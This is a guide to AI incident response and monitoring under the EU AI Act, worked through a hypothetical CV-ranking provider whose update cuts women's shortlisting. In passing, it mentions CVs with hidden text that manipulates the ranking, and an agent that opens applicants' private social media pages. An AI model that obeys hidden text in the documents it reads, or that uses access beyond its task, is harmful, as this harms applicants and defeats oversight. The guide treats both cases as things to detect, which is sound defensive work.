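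Reports from outsiders are harder to collect. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests channels for internal reports, user complaints and alerts from suppliers, but a rejected job applicant is not an employee, a user or a supplier. The applicant probably does not know that the Irish company exists, so any complaint will go to the employer. Sidhu and colleagues point out that when harm is spread thinly, detection may depend entirely on reports from the people affected. The employer's rejection letter should say how to question the result, and the employer should forward any complaint about the ranking to the provider. One complaint will rarely prove anything, so the provider should record the system version, the employer and the type of problem for each complaint, and review them together every week.

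The contact list comes next and should give two people at each customer and supplier, the authorities in Ireland, Germany and Spain, the data protection authorities, outside lawyers and the insurer. Nelson and colleagues advise that only designated people should contact regulators, which reduces the risk of two employees giving different accounts. Somebody should ring the numbers every few months and keep a copy of the list outside the company's network in case the network fails.

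### Short procedures for likely incidents

No company can write a procedure for everything. Nelson and colleagues suggest starting with the most common kinds of incident and with tasks that staff may have to do urgently. The CV-ranking company might begin with a fall in results for one group, an unexpected change in a supplier's model, a leak of applicants' data, and CVs with hidden text that manipulates the ranking.

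A procedure should fit on a page or two. The Coalition for Secure AI gives each of its "playbooks" the same parts: the type of incident, how to detect it, how to grade it, containment steps, recovery and prepared messages. For unequal results, the page might read:

1. Start when the weekly shortlisting rates for men and women differ by more than one percentage point.
2. Within an hour, check the calculation and find out whether the gap affects one employer or many.
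3. Grade the incident and call the incident lead.
4. Save the evidence, then return to the last good version or pause the ranking.
5. Tell the legal lead, who starts the assessment for the authorities, and send employers the prepared message.
6. Record each decision, its time and who made it.

The check in step 2 is necessary because chance alone would produce a gap of more than one point in about four weeks a year, even with 10,000 applications from each sex. A three-point gap would almost never arise by chance.

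### A four-level severity scale

Staff need a quick way to decide which problem to handle first and how fast to act. The example scale below uses four criteria: the kind of harm, the number of people affected, whether the harm is reversible and whether it is ongoing. Level 2 applies if the harm is serious and the incident meets at least one of the other three criteria in that row.

| Level | Harm | People | Reversible? | Still going on? | Response time |
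|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: critical | Death, serious injury or serious disruption of an essential service, actual or likely | Any number | Either | Either | Lead takes over within 15 minutes, day or night; decision on stopping within 1 hour |
| 2: high | Serious effect on people's rights, work, income or private data | More than 100 | No, or only with difficulty | Yes | Lead takes over within 1 hour, day or night; decision on stopping within 4 hours |
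| 3: moderate | Any other actual harm | Any number | Either | Either | Lead takes over the same working day; decision within 2 working days |
| 4: low | None yet (near miss) | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | Review within 5 working days |

The fall in the shortlisting of women belongs at level 2. The harm is serious because someone left off a shortlist can miss out on a job. The incident also meets the other three criteria: about 300 women a week lose a place, the fall is continuing, and an employer cannot easily restore a place once it has filled the job. It is not level 1 because nobody's life or health is in danger. If the alert reached the person on call at 10:00 on Monday 6 March, the lead would take over by 11:00 and decide by 14:00. About 40 more women would lose a place with each further day.

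The company may have to contact many more people than were harmed. Nobody can tell which 300 women would have made the shortlist under the old version, so the company would have to treat all 8,300 women rejected in a week as possibly affected.

Smaller cases fall lower on the scale. If a recruiter set a filter wrongly and the system rejected 12 applicants, but the recruiter restored them that afternoon before any interviews, the incident would be level 3. If a test had caught the February update before release, the incident would have been a near miss at level 4. Staff can respond to a near miss more slowly, but they should investigate it as thoroughly as the harm it could have caused warrants. They should grade an incident on the worst plausible reading of the early facts and change the level as they learn more.

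The thresholds are a matter of judgement. A company with five employees cannot promise to answer within 15 minutes at night, but if its system could kill someone, it should pay for night cover or reconsider selling the product.

Cybersecurity criteria would have led to the wrong severity level here. Nelson and colleagues suggest factors such as the importance of the affected asset, the effect on functions and data, the type of attacker and how easily the organisation can recover. A skewed ranking would score low on most of them. The Coalition for Secure AI's criteria fit better because they include the effect on customers and exposure to regulators, but the Coalition sets no severity levels or response times.

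The severity level determines how quickly staff act, but not whether the law requires a report. The definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) sets no minimum number of people affected, so a level 3 case may be reportable and the legal lead should see it too.

### One plan or two

A company with a security incident plan has to decide whether to extend it to AI or write a separate one. A single plan removes the need for a second on-call team and avoids an argument at the start of an incident about which plan applies. The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) by Japan's AI Safety Institute notes that staff often detect an AI incident as an ordinary security incident and discover only later that the AI system caused it.

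The case for a separate plan is that AI incidents need different people and different evidence than security incidents do. A security team knows how to isolate a laptop but may not know whether a three-point gap between men and women in a system's results matters. In a general plan, AI may also get only a paragraph at the back of a long document that nobody in the product team reads.

For most companies, a single incident response plan with AI-specific definitions, severity criteria and procedures is best. The Japanese institute and the Coalition for Secure AI both present their work as an extension of existing incident response. A separate AI plan makes more sense for a manufacturer whose AI is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, and that already has a safety team handling user reports. Even then, the two plans should share a contact list and a rule on who leads when both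 apply.

### A central team or product teams

Product teams know their model and can often find in an hour a fault that would take an outsider a week. But a team that approved an update has a motive to believe it was harmless. A central incident response team has no such stake. It also gets more practice because it handles incidents across all products, while any one product may have a serious problem only every few years. It may also notice that two products failed because of the same supplier.

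Nelson and colleagues accept that large organisations may have several response teams, as long as they belong to one coordinated body and share procedures and training. A sensible division has the product team investigate and repair while someone outside it sets the severity level and decides whether to stop the system. The Irish company may be too small for a central team, but it could still give the incident lead's role to a manager who does not report to the head of product.

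### Stopping by default or only on proof

The hardest choice is whether to stop a system while the evidence is incomplete. People who want proof before stopping it point out that stopping also does harm. Without hiring software, for example, employers would suddenly have to read every application themselves, and tired recruiters may be no fairer than the software. There will also be false alarms, and customers who experience several may begin to ignore warnings. Staff at Japan's AI Safety Institute say that a company that cannot locate a fault tends to shut down everything, so they recommend building systems in which the company can isolate the smallest affected part.

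The argument for stopping by default is that proving the cause can take weeks, while the harm continues. Waiting also shifts the burden from the company to people who had no say.

The AI Act settles part of this dispute. Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 20 requires a provider to take corrective action immediately if it has reason to consider that its system does not conform to the Act. A plan that allowed a system to be stopped only on proof of a problem would conflict with these duties once they apply.

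How to handle weaker signals and what "stopping" should mean for a given system remain open questions. The CV ranking is a simple case because the January version is available and easy to restore. A hospital system that warns of sepsis is much harder, since switching it off could leave patients without any warning. The inventory should therefore record a safe fallback for each system, chosen in advance by people who understand its use. At levels 1 and 2, the incident lead should move to that fallback unless there is a written reason not to. At levels 3 and 4, the lead can wait for better evidence unless the law requires suspension.

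### Contract terms

Much of the plan depends on other companies, and terms are hard to negotiate with them during an incident. The AI Act requires a written agreement only between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, but it also gives providers and deployers duties that are hard to carry out without an agreement between them. The supplier rule applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, so a two-year supply contract signed in late 2026 will still be in force when the rule takes effect.

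**Notice from deployers.** Article 26(5) tells deployers to inform the provider of a serious incident "immediately", but doesn't set a deadline in hours. The general reporting limit is 15 days from the awareness date, and the deployer's knowledge can start that period where applicable. If an employer kept a problem to itself for 12 days, the provider might have three days left. The contract could require a phone call and an email within 24 hours of any suspected serious incident, and a weekly summary of complaints and odd results. The employer should not have to prove anything first. No confidentiality clause should stop either side from talking to an authority, because deployers have their own duty to inform the market surveillance authority.

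**Access to logs.** Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but the Act gives providers no general right to see a deployer's logs. Japan's AI Safety Institute describes a hypothetical case in which a company passes wrong instructions from its AI system to a business partner. The developer of the base model denies fault, and the firm that fine-tuned it has no training logs to show what happened. The customer gives up and suspends its use of AI. To avoid this, the contract should specify which logs each side keeps, for how long, and how quickly it must hand them over or stop deleting them. The Irish company also needs each employer's permission to use applicants' data to compare results for men and women, because it will usually process that data on the employers' behalf and an instruction to "rank candidates" may not cover monitoring.

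**Notice of model changes.** If the company had built its ranking on an outside supplier's language model, Article 25(4) would require a written agreement with the supplier, but it sets no notice period for changes. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) warns that supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act suggest, so the contract should not rely on the legal labels alone. Reasonable terms would be 30 days' notice of a planned change, immediate notice of an emergency fix or a known fault, a version number with every output, and access to the old version for at least 90 days, without which the company might be unable to return to the January version.

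**Rights to suspend.** An employer that suspends the system because the law requires it should not owe a penalty or a minimum usage fee for that period. The provider needs the right to switch customers to an older version, or to turn the ranking off, without first getting each customer's consent. Nelson and colleagues recommend that contracts specify a service provider's authority to act on a customer's behalf, including whether it may deactivate a service immediately. The employer should get immediate notice and instructions for working without the ranking. Suppliers may also reserve the right to cut off the provider, for example over suspected misuse, so that clause should include a warning period and a contact who is available at night.

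Copying responsibilities from a published framework into these contracts can cause confusion, because the framework may define roles differently from the AI Act. The Coalition for Secure AI divides duties between "providers", such as developers of base models, and "consumers", who include application developers, and it assigns incident detection to consumers. If the Irish company used somebody else's model, it would be a consumer in the coalition's terms but a provider under the AI Act, with its own duty to monitor the system after sale. A contract that used both sets of terms could leave each side believing that the other was responsible for monitoring.

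A small company may find that a large model supplier refuses to change its standard terms. Article 25(4) helps because it places the duty to reach an agreement on the supplier as well as the provider, but it doesn't specify which notice period or log format is enough. If the supplier won't promise notice of changes, the company can keep its product on one model version where the supplier allows this, run the same test CVs through it daily and have a simpler ranking method ready. For exempt open-source components, there may be nobody to sign an agreement, so the company should keep its own copy of the version it tested and assign an employee to follow fault reports.

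## Linking tests before release to monitoring in use

The Irish company's procedure for unequal results starts when the weekly shortlisting rates for men and women differ by more than one percentage point. The AI Act does not set this threshold, so someone has to choose it. If it is too low, staff will get too many false alarms, and if it is too high, they will miss a fall like the one in February. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test before sale, monitor afterwards and use what they learn to update the risk assessment. For Annex III systems, these duties start on 2 December 2027, a month before the company's first sale.

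### From a listed risk to an alarm

According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, a provider must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before sale, it must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". In practice, the provider must decide what to measure, and how often the system may go wrong, before seeing the results. Article 15 adds that the instructions for use must declare the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. The system must also perform "consistently" throughout its life, but the Act does not define that word. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these rules. Until standards or courts fill the gaps, each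 provider has to set its own limits and defend them.

For simple failures, the failure rate found in tests can be used to set an alarm threshold for monitoring. Suppose tests find that the system cannot read 0.5% of CVs. In a week with 20,000 applications, staff should expect about 100 unreadable CVs, and that total will typically vary by about ten by chance. An alarm set at 130 would therefore rarely sound without a real cause.

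The test result is uncertain, though. If the company tested 2,000 CVs and found ten failures, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.25% to 0.9%, or 50 to 180 failures a week. The first threshold is therefore provisional, and staff should revise it after a few weeks of real use.

Detecting differences between groups requires larger tests. With 500 CVs from each sex, chance alone typically moves the gap in shortlisting rates by about 2.5 points, so a test of that size could easily have missed the February problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gap at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 2,600 CVs from each sex. An easier method is to run past applications through both the old and new versions. The CVs are the same, so any change in the shortlists comes from the software.

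Each risk the company decides to monitor then gets a row in a table of alerts. The row for unequal results might contain the following entries.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | An update makes the system shortlist fewer women |
| Measure | Men's shortlisting rate minus women's |
| Test result before release | 20% for each sex on past applications |
| Expected in use | No gap; chance typically moves it by 0.57 points a week |
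| Data | Applications to all 40 employers, sorted by system version |
| Frequency | Every Monday, for the previous week |
| Alert thresholds | Over 1 point in either direction: check within an hour. Over 2 points: call the incident lead at once |
| False alarms | About four a year at 1 point; about one in 50 years at 2 points |
| Missed cases | A lasting gap of 1.7 points would escape the 1-point alert in about one week in ten |
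| Owner | The data scientist on call, with a named deputy |
| Procedure | "Unequal results" |
| Next review | After the next update, or in six months |

The owner and the procedure matter as much as the statistics, because an alert sent to a shared mailbox may go unanswered. Entries on false alarms and missed cases are less common, but Sidhu and colleagues recommend that organisations set their tolerance for both in advance.

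The law doesn't require that much precision. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) criticises the Act's monitoring duties for lacking an error budget, meaning a stated amount of failure allowed before a provider must act. The Act also doesn't specify how confident a provider must be that its system complies, or how long a test result remains valid. The criticism is fair, but a provider can set all three itself, and the table row above gives them for one risk.

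### What a monitoring plan must cover

The alert table belongs in the post-market monitoring plan. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider to document a monitoring system proportionate to the technology and its risks. The provider must use this system to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse performance data for as long as the product is in use, to check that it still meets the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2. A provider that only waits for complaints would not comply. Where relevant, the analysis must cover interaction with other AI systems. For the CV-ranking company, that could include the chatbots applicants use to write their CVs.

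The plan is part of the technical documentation, so the company must have it ready before the first sale. Under the original Act, the Commission had to adopt a binding template for the plan and a list of required elements by 2 February 2026, as the older wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72* shows. The European Union withdrew the Commission's power to do so in July 2026, to let providers fit the plan to their own organisation. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027.

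Recital 41 of the amending regulation describes the new template as voluntary, but Article 72 does not use the word. Article 72(4) even refers to "using the template" when makers of regulated products, such as medical devices, add AI monitoring to a system they already run under product law. Banks and insurers have the same option for certain high-risk systems, such as credit scoring. Given the recital, an authority probably could not penalise a provider merely for using another format.

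The Act also does not prescribe a method of analysis, as *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out. The NIST centre for AI standards held three workshops with practitioners in 2025, and the resulting report, *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), records their repeated calls for guidance on methods.

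In the meantime, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers a useful set of questions. It asks which measures the provider uses, how often it checks them and where people are involved. It also asks how the plan detects changes in data, declining performance and new risks to fundamental rights, and how the results lead to corrective action. A plan that answers these questions for the CV-ranking system would contain:

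- the alert table, with the reasons for each threshold;
- the data that the company collects itself and the data it needs from employers;
- the method for each calculation, including what to do about missing data;
- a schedule of checks, with extra ones after each update;
- the route from an alert to the incident procedure and back to the risk assessment;
- the person who approves changes to the plan.

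A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 management system can reuse some of its documents for a monitoring plan. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches such plans to the standard's clauses on documents (7.5), effects on people (8.4) and measurement (9.1).

Plans for physical machines also need to cover how to move the machine safely from one state to another. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for autonomous robots, includes this along with what to monitor, when to respond and how to document the result. A software company can switch to an older version in seconds, but a robot carrying a load may first have to put it down.

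### What employers must supply

The Irish company knows whom its system shortlisted, but only the employers know whom they interviewed and hired. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, but does not give the provider a right to it. The contract should therefore require each employer's weekly summary of complaints and odd results to include the number of applicants, shortlisted candidates, interviews and hires for each sex. The summary should also cover any changes recruiters make to the ranking and any new kind of job for which the employer uses the system.

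Even if only half of applicants stated their sex, a week's data from all 40 employers would still show the February fall clearly, as long as those who answered were typical of the rest.

Ethnicity, disability and religion are harder to monitor than sex because data protection law treats them as special categories, which organisations may not normally process. The new Article 4a of the AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data exceptionally, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers must restrict access to the data, keep it secure and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. Deployers may also use such data under similar conditions, but have no duty to. Recital 9 explains that the permission is available before the high-risk rules apply so that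 providers can prepare.

Article 4a makes it difficult to combine data because one of its conditions bars the user of the data from transmitting it to "other parties" or letting them access it. Read literally, this would stop an employer from sending individual applicants' ethnicity to the provider. Employers could instead calculate the totals and send only those, although a total of one or two people may still identify somebody. The company should ask a data protection lawyer before it designs this part of the plan.

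### Logs and the employer's duty to monitor

Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs are meant to help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's post-market monitoring, and let deployers monitor the system in use. The Act lists minimum log contents, such as the time of each use and the database searched, only for remote biometric identification systems. Providers of other high-risk systems decide what to record.

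For each application, the Irish company should record the time, employer, job, system version, score, rank, and whether the system shortlisted the applicant. Without the version number, the company could not separate results from before and after an update. It would also need a way to link the log to the applicant's sex while keeping that information out of the ranking model and hidden from the recruiter.

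A complete log of inputs and outputs can still contain little information about how people used the system. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which conventional logs don't capture. For example, the ranking log might show that a recruiter approved a shortlist, but not that the recruiter did so in four seconds without opening any CVs. Recording how long recruiters spend and which CVs they open would fill this gap. It would also be a form of employee monitoring, so an employer should establish what the law allows and consult workers' representatives where the law requires it.

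Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, inform the provider, so an employer that follows poor instructions will monitor the wrong things. The instructions for the CV-ranking system should ask recruiters to report shortlists that look odd, applicants the system ranked far too low, and complaints. The instructions should not rely on an employer to compare the rankings of men and women every week, because one employer has too few applicants for the comparison to be useful. Banks and other financial institutions can fulfil this monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

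### What each signal can miss

The most direct signal is how well the system's predictions match later outcomes. A hospital can compare a predicted illness with the eventual diagnosis, and a bank can see who repaid a loan. But this comparison comes late, and in recruitment it covers only the people hired. An employer may learn after six months whether a new employee is good at the job, but will never learn how the rejected applicants would have done. So if the February version wrongly rejected 300 capable women a week, the performance of those hired might not change.

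Overall accuracy can also stay level while something else goes wrong. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, describes a triage system in a hospital emergency department. An outbreak of respiratory disease brings in more older patients, so the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month while the hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy remains stable, but a review of patient charts shows that the system's explanations have become useless to doctors. The provider had sold licences to twelve healthcare institutions, none of which could have detected this problem from the accuracy figures.

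Shifts in input data are quicker to detect because nobody has to wait for an outcome. Software compares recent inputs with a reference set and raises an alert when they differ. One common measure, the population stability index (PSI), sorts values such as age into bins and compares the share in each bin with the reference. Many companies treat a PSI above 0.2 as a warning.

With small samples, this warning is almost worthless. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, tested five detection methods on a public dataset of about 30,000 people, drawing one batch a day for 30 days with no real shift. PSI gave false alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50 records and on 29 days with batches of 100. The average fell to 12.2 days at 150 records and 1.6 at 200, and there were almost no false alarms from 300 records upwards. Spreading 50 records over ten bins leaves about five in each, and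 by a standard approximation chance alone then gives an average PSI of about 0.18 for every feature. An employer in the example receives about 70 applications a day, so a daily PSI check would give a false alarm almost every day, while a weekly check, with 500 applications, would give almost none.

A good detector must catch real shifts as well as avoid false alarms. In Singh's tests, the maximum mean discrepancy method hardly ever gave a false alarm, but it missed nearly all the real shifts. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole distribution of a value, did best, detecting up to 90% of days with a real shift. These results come from one dataset and an artificial change in one feature, age, so they support testing detectors on one's own data rather than relying on this ranking.

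In the February case, even a perfect detector of input shifts would have raised no alert, because the model had changed while the applicants had stayed the same. A large input shift can also be harmless, such as when all applicants adopt a new CV format.

Comparing results between groups is the right signal for the February fall, but it works only for groups that the company records and that are large enough. If 2% of applicants reported a disability, the company would receive 400 applications from them a week, and a three-point fall in their shortlisting rate would take about four weeks to show clearly. A fall in a combined group, such as women over 55 in one country, would take longer to show. The comparison also would not reveal a fault that harms both sexes equally, so the company should track each group's rate as well as the gap between groups.

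Recruiters' changes to the ranking are another early warning, especially if they become more frequent after an update. A fall in these overrides is ambiguous, because the ranking may have improved or recruiters may have stopped checking it. Recruiters can also move up only the applicants they look at, so if they read only the top fifth of the list, their overrides will reveal almost nothing about the women who dropped out of that fifth.

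Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, but their number depends on how many people use the system and how many know that they can complain. Mengesha and colleagues warn that raw incident counts combine how readily people report, how widely a system is used, and how often it does harm. They recommend defining the people at risk, their exposure, the harmful event and the period before counting anything. The CV-ranking company, for example, might ask how many of the women who apply through the system complain about the result each month. If the number of employers and the number of complaints both double, the system has probably not got worse.

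Counting reports can also hide the scale of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But some of the 2025 entries covered many people, so the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between about 10,000 and 110,000. A company would make the same mistake on a smaller scale if it logged an employer's complaint about 50 applicants as a single case.

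The company needs to record each action of an AI agent, which carries out tasks in several steps and uses tools such as search engines or databases. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) notes that a good final answer can hide repeated loops, unnecessary tool calls or an unsafe action. For example, an agent that ranks job applicants might return a sensible list after opening their private social media pages, and only the record of its actions would show this. Such records miss whatever the agent does through a tool that keeps no log. They also don't reliably explain why the agent acted, and they soon become too long to read in full. The company should therefore set automatic alerts for actions that the agent must never take, and have people read a sample of the rest.

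### The February update in numbers

The weekly check on Monday 6 March 2028 compares 10,000 men, of whom the system shortlisted 20%, with 10,000 women, of whom it shortlisted 17%. The usual test divides the gap by the amount that chance would typically produce. Taking both sexes together, the system shortlisted 18.5%, so the calculation is:

z = (0.20 − 0.17) / √(0.185 × 0.815 × (1/10,000 + 1/10,000)) = 0.03 / 0.0055 ≈ 5.5

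If the system treated men and women alike, z would be above 2 or below −2 in about one week in 20, and beyond 3 in either direction about once in 370 weeks. A value of 5.5 practically rules out chance. The same three-point gap looks very different in smaller samples:

| Data | Applications from each sex | z | How often chance gives a gap at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| One employer, one week | 250 | 0.9 | 39 times in 100 |
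| One employer, 12 weeks | 3,000 | 3.0 | 3 times in 1,000 |
| All employers, one day | 1,430 | 2.1 | 4 times in 100 |
| All employers, three days | 4,290 | 3.6 | Once in about 3,000 |
| All employers, one week | 10,000 | 5.5 | Once in about 20 million |

An employer using only its own figures would need about 12 weeks of data to be as certain as the provider is after about two days. By then, the system would have left about 90 women off that employer's shortlists and about 3,600 off shortlists across all employers.

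The provider could also act sooner by checking the first three days after each update as a whole against a threshold of two points. Chance alone would exceed that threshold after about one update in 50. Checking after three days instead of a full week would spare about 170 women.

Another widely used alert, the four-fifths rule, would have missed the problem. Under this rule, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. In the example, the women's rate of 17% is 85% of the highest rate, 20%, so it passes. The rule would trigger an alert only if the women's rate fell below 16%, at which point more than 400 women a week would be losing their places. Under the US guidelines, smaller differences can also matter if they are both statistically and practically significant.

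The rule has no legal force in the EU, where equality law sets no fixed percentage. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a smaller disparity may be evidence of sex discrimination if it is persistent and relatively constant over a long period. A company that uses 0.8 as its only threshold could therefore collect months of such evidence without receiving an alert.

### Choosing thresholds and combining data

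A threshold makes sense only for a particular sample size. If the company applied the one-point threshold to each employer separately, each employer's alarm would go off in almost four weeks out of five with nothing wrong, because chance typically moves a single employer's weekly gap by 3.6 points. Limiting false alarms to about six a year across all 40 employers would require a weekly threshold of about 11 points for each. That is too high to catch the February fall, but it would catch a serious problem at a single employer.

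Combining all the data, however, can hide a problem at a single employer. Suppose one employer changed a setting and its shortlisting rate for women fell from 20% to 8%. The rate for women across all employers would fall by only 0.3 percentage points, which nobody would notice, while that employer's own figures would give a z of 3.9. The company therefore needs a narrow threshold for the combined data and a wide one for each employer.

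A gap can also be statistically significant but too small to matter in practice. With 520,000 applications from each sex over a full year, a gap of 0.15 points would be significant. The company should first decide how large a gap it will accept, and then work out how much data it needs to detect a gap of that size. The test protects against reacting to chance, but deciding what gap is acceptable is a decision about how people are treated, so the incident lead and the legal lead should agree to it along with the data scientists.

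A gap in the combined figures does not prove that the ranking treats anyone unfairly. For example, the system might shortlist 10% of applicants for the most sought-after jobs and 30% for the others. If half of the men's applications but 65% of the women's were for the sought-after jobs, the overall rates would be 20% for men and 17% for women, as in March, even though men and women had the same chance in every job. The standard remedy is to compare men and women within each employer or type of job and then combine the differences, using a method such as the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test. In the February case the gap would remain, because the rate for women fell at each employer.

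Combining data also assumes that all the employers use the same system. Ferrario argues that the AI Act has no clear test for when two installations count as the same, which matters when a provider applies a finding from one customer to another. The company can group monitoring results by version and settings, and separate any employer whose configuration differs from the rest.

Each additional measure brings more false alarms. A company that checked ten measures every week, with an alert whenever z went beyond about 2, would get around 26 false alarms a year. Raising the limit to 3 would cut them to one or two, but the company would react more slowly to small changes. The Bonferroni correction formalises this approach by dividing the accepted rate of false alarms by the number of tests. Singh reports that it substantially reduced false alarms but also made detectors less sensitive. However,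 the detailed counts for days without any shift are the same with and without the correction, so the experiment is weak evidence that it reduces false alarms. The loss of sensitivity follows mathematically from the stricter limit.

The right limit depends on how much harm false alarms and missed problems would each do. A high limit reduces false alarms, which people learn to ignore when they receive many, but it also misses more real problems. Checking a one-point gap takes a data scientist perhaps an hour, four times a year, while missing a three-point gap keeps 300 women a week off a shortlist, so a sensitive threshold is clearly worthwhile here. The company would need much stronger evidence if every alert automatically switched off the ranking for 40 employers, which is why the alert table has a lower threshold for checking and a higher one for calling the incident lead.

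### Keeping the thresholds honest

Sidhu and colleagues recommend recalibrating thresholds regularly and after major changes to the system. This is sensible, but if the company had reset its baseline after the February update, a rate of 17% for women would have become the baseline and the alarm would not have sounded. Staff should compare each version with both the previous one and a fixed reference from the original tests, and only someone outside the product team should be able to change that reference.

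Retraining can also entrench the error. If the company trained its next model on the shortlists from late February, the model would learn from the system's mistakes. Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn in use to eliminate or reduce such feedback loops as far as possible. A company that retrains its model by hand every few months should take the same precaution and leave out data from any period under investigation.

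Providers must also use monitoring results to update the risk assessment. Article 9(2)(c) requires them to evaluate new risks that appear in the monitoring data. After the February fall, the company should raise its estimate of how likely an update is to harm one group, and add a comparison of men and women to the tests that every later version must pass. It should do the same after a near miss.

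There is little evidence on how well monitoring works in live use. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources on monitoring, 37 of them academic and the rest from companies and practitioners. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine had evaluated monitoring in a live system. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from non-academic sources and vendors' claims. No source covered a whole system from incoming data to business results. The review also found that software already does much of the observing and alerting, while people still do much of the setting up of monitors, investigating alerts and responding to them.

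A provider should therefore test its alarms as well as its model. The Irish company could copy the shortlists from an ordinary week in January, remove 300 women from the copy, and run the Monday check on it. If the check doesn't trigger a phone call, the company has found the fault in its alarm before an applicant is harmed.

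## Deciding whether an event is a serious incident

While the engineers look into the fall on 6 March 2028, the Irish company's legal lead has to decide whether it is a serious incident under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, which the provider must report. The severity level doesn't determine this. A company will break the law if it sets its reporting threshold too high, but reporting every odd result will waste its own time and the authority's.

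### The four harms

An incident or malfunction is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the four harms in Article 3(49):

- (a) somebody dies or suffers serious harm to their health;
- (b) the running of critical infrastructure is disrupted seriously and irreversibly;
- (c) somebody breaches an obligation in EU law that exists to protect fundamental rights;
- (d) property or the environment suffers serious harm.

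The original Act gave the European Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on reporting, but the Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) still appeared to be the latest version in early December 2026. The draft is the best available sign of how the Commission interprets the law, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle its meaning. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), Latham & Watkins expected further changes because the draft contained so many placeholders.

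Almost any error can count as an incident or malfunction. The European Commission gives misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour as examples, and advises against distinguishing strictly between the two terms. The difficult questions are about the harm and its cause.

In the draft, serious harm to health includes life-threatening illness or injury, temporary or permanent impairment of the body, a new or longer hospital stay, serious psychological disease, and medical or surgical treatment to prevent a life-threatening condition or an impairment. Staff could easily mistake this last case for a near miss. If a faulty reading delays treatment and surgeons then have to operate to prevent permanent damage, the patient has already suffered serious harm.

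A disruption of critical infrastructure has to be both serious and irreversible. The draft defines "serious" broadly enough to include even "disruption in social and economic activities", but its standard for "irreversible" is much stricter. Its examples of irreversible disruption include having to rebuild physical infrastructure, permanently losing patient records, and losing a power substation that would take years to replace. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, which had nothing to do with AI, would probably not have counted as irreversible because operators restored the supply within about a day. A similar blackout caused by an AI system could still qualify under (a) if somebody died.

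Infringements of fundamental rights are the hardest to judge. One relevant obligation is Directive 2006/54/EC's ban on sex discrimination in recruitment. Point (c) doesn't contain the word "serious", so on a literal reading one unlawful rejection would be enough. The European Commission reads it narrowly and says that only infringements that significantly interfere with rights under the EU's Charter "on a large scale" should be reportable. Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) interprets this as excluding one-off or minor problems from the reporting duty.

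The Commission's argument for a large-scale test is reasonable, because the Act calls these incidents "serious" and authorities can't deal with every small breach. But the words "large scale" do not appear in Article 3(49). The OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, which the Commission reproduces in a footnote, does require a "serious" violation of human rights, so the EU could have included the same requirement. A court might well hold that a single grave case is reportable, for example if a false biometric match led police to detain an innocent person for a week. Providers should not rely on the large-scale test in such cases.

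According to the draft, property damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The cost should exceed 5% of the purchase price, but it is not decisive. A €3,000 dent in a €40,000 van would exceed the €2,000 minimum, but probably wouldn't count if the van could still make its deliveries. The Commission also considers cultural value and the effect on people's livelihoods. For environmental damage, it considers how far the damage extends, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible.

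### Direct and indirect causes

In many high-risk uses, a doctor, bank clerk or recruiter acts on the system's output, and the harm follows from that person's decision. The definition of a serious incident covers these cases because it includes harm caused "directly or indirectly". The European Commission treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it, which lawyers call a but-for test. In one of its examples of an indirect link, a doctor relies on a system's wrong analysis of a medical image, and the patient is harmed by the resulting misdiagnosis or wrong treatment. In another, a lender refuses a loan because a credit-scoring system wrongly flagged the applicant as unreliable.

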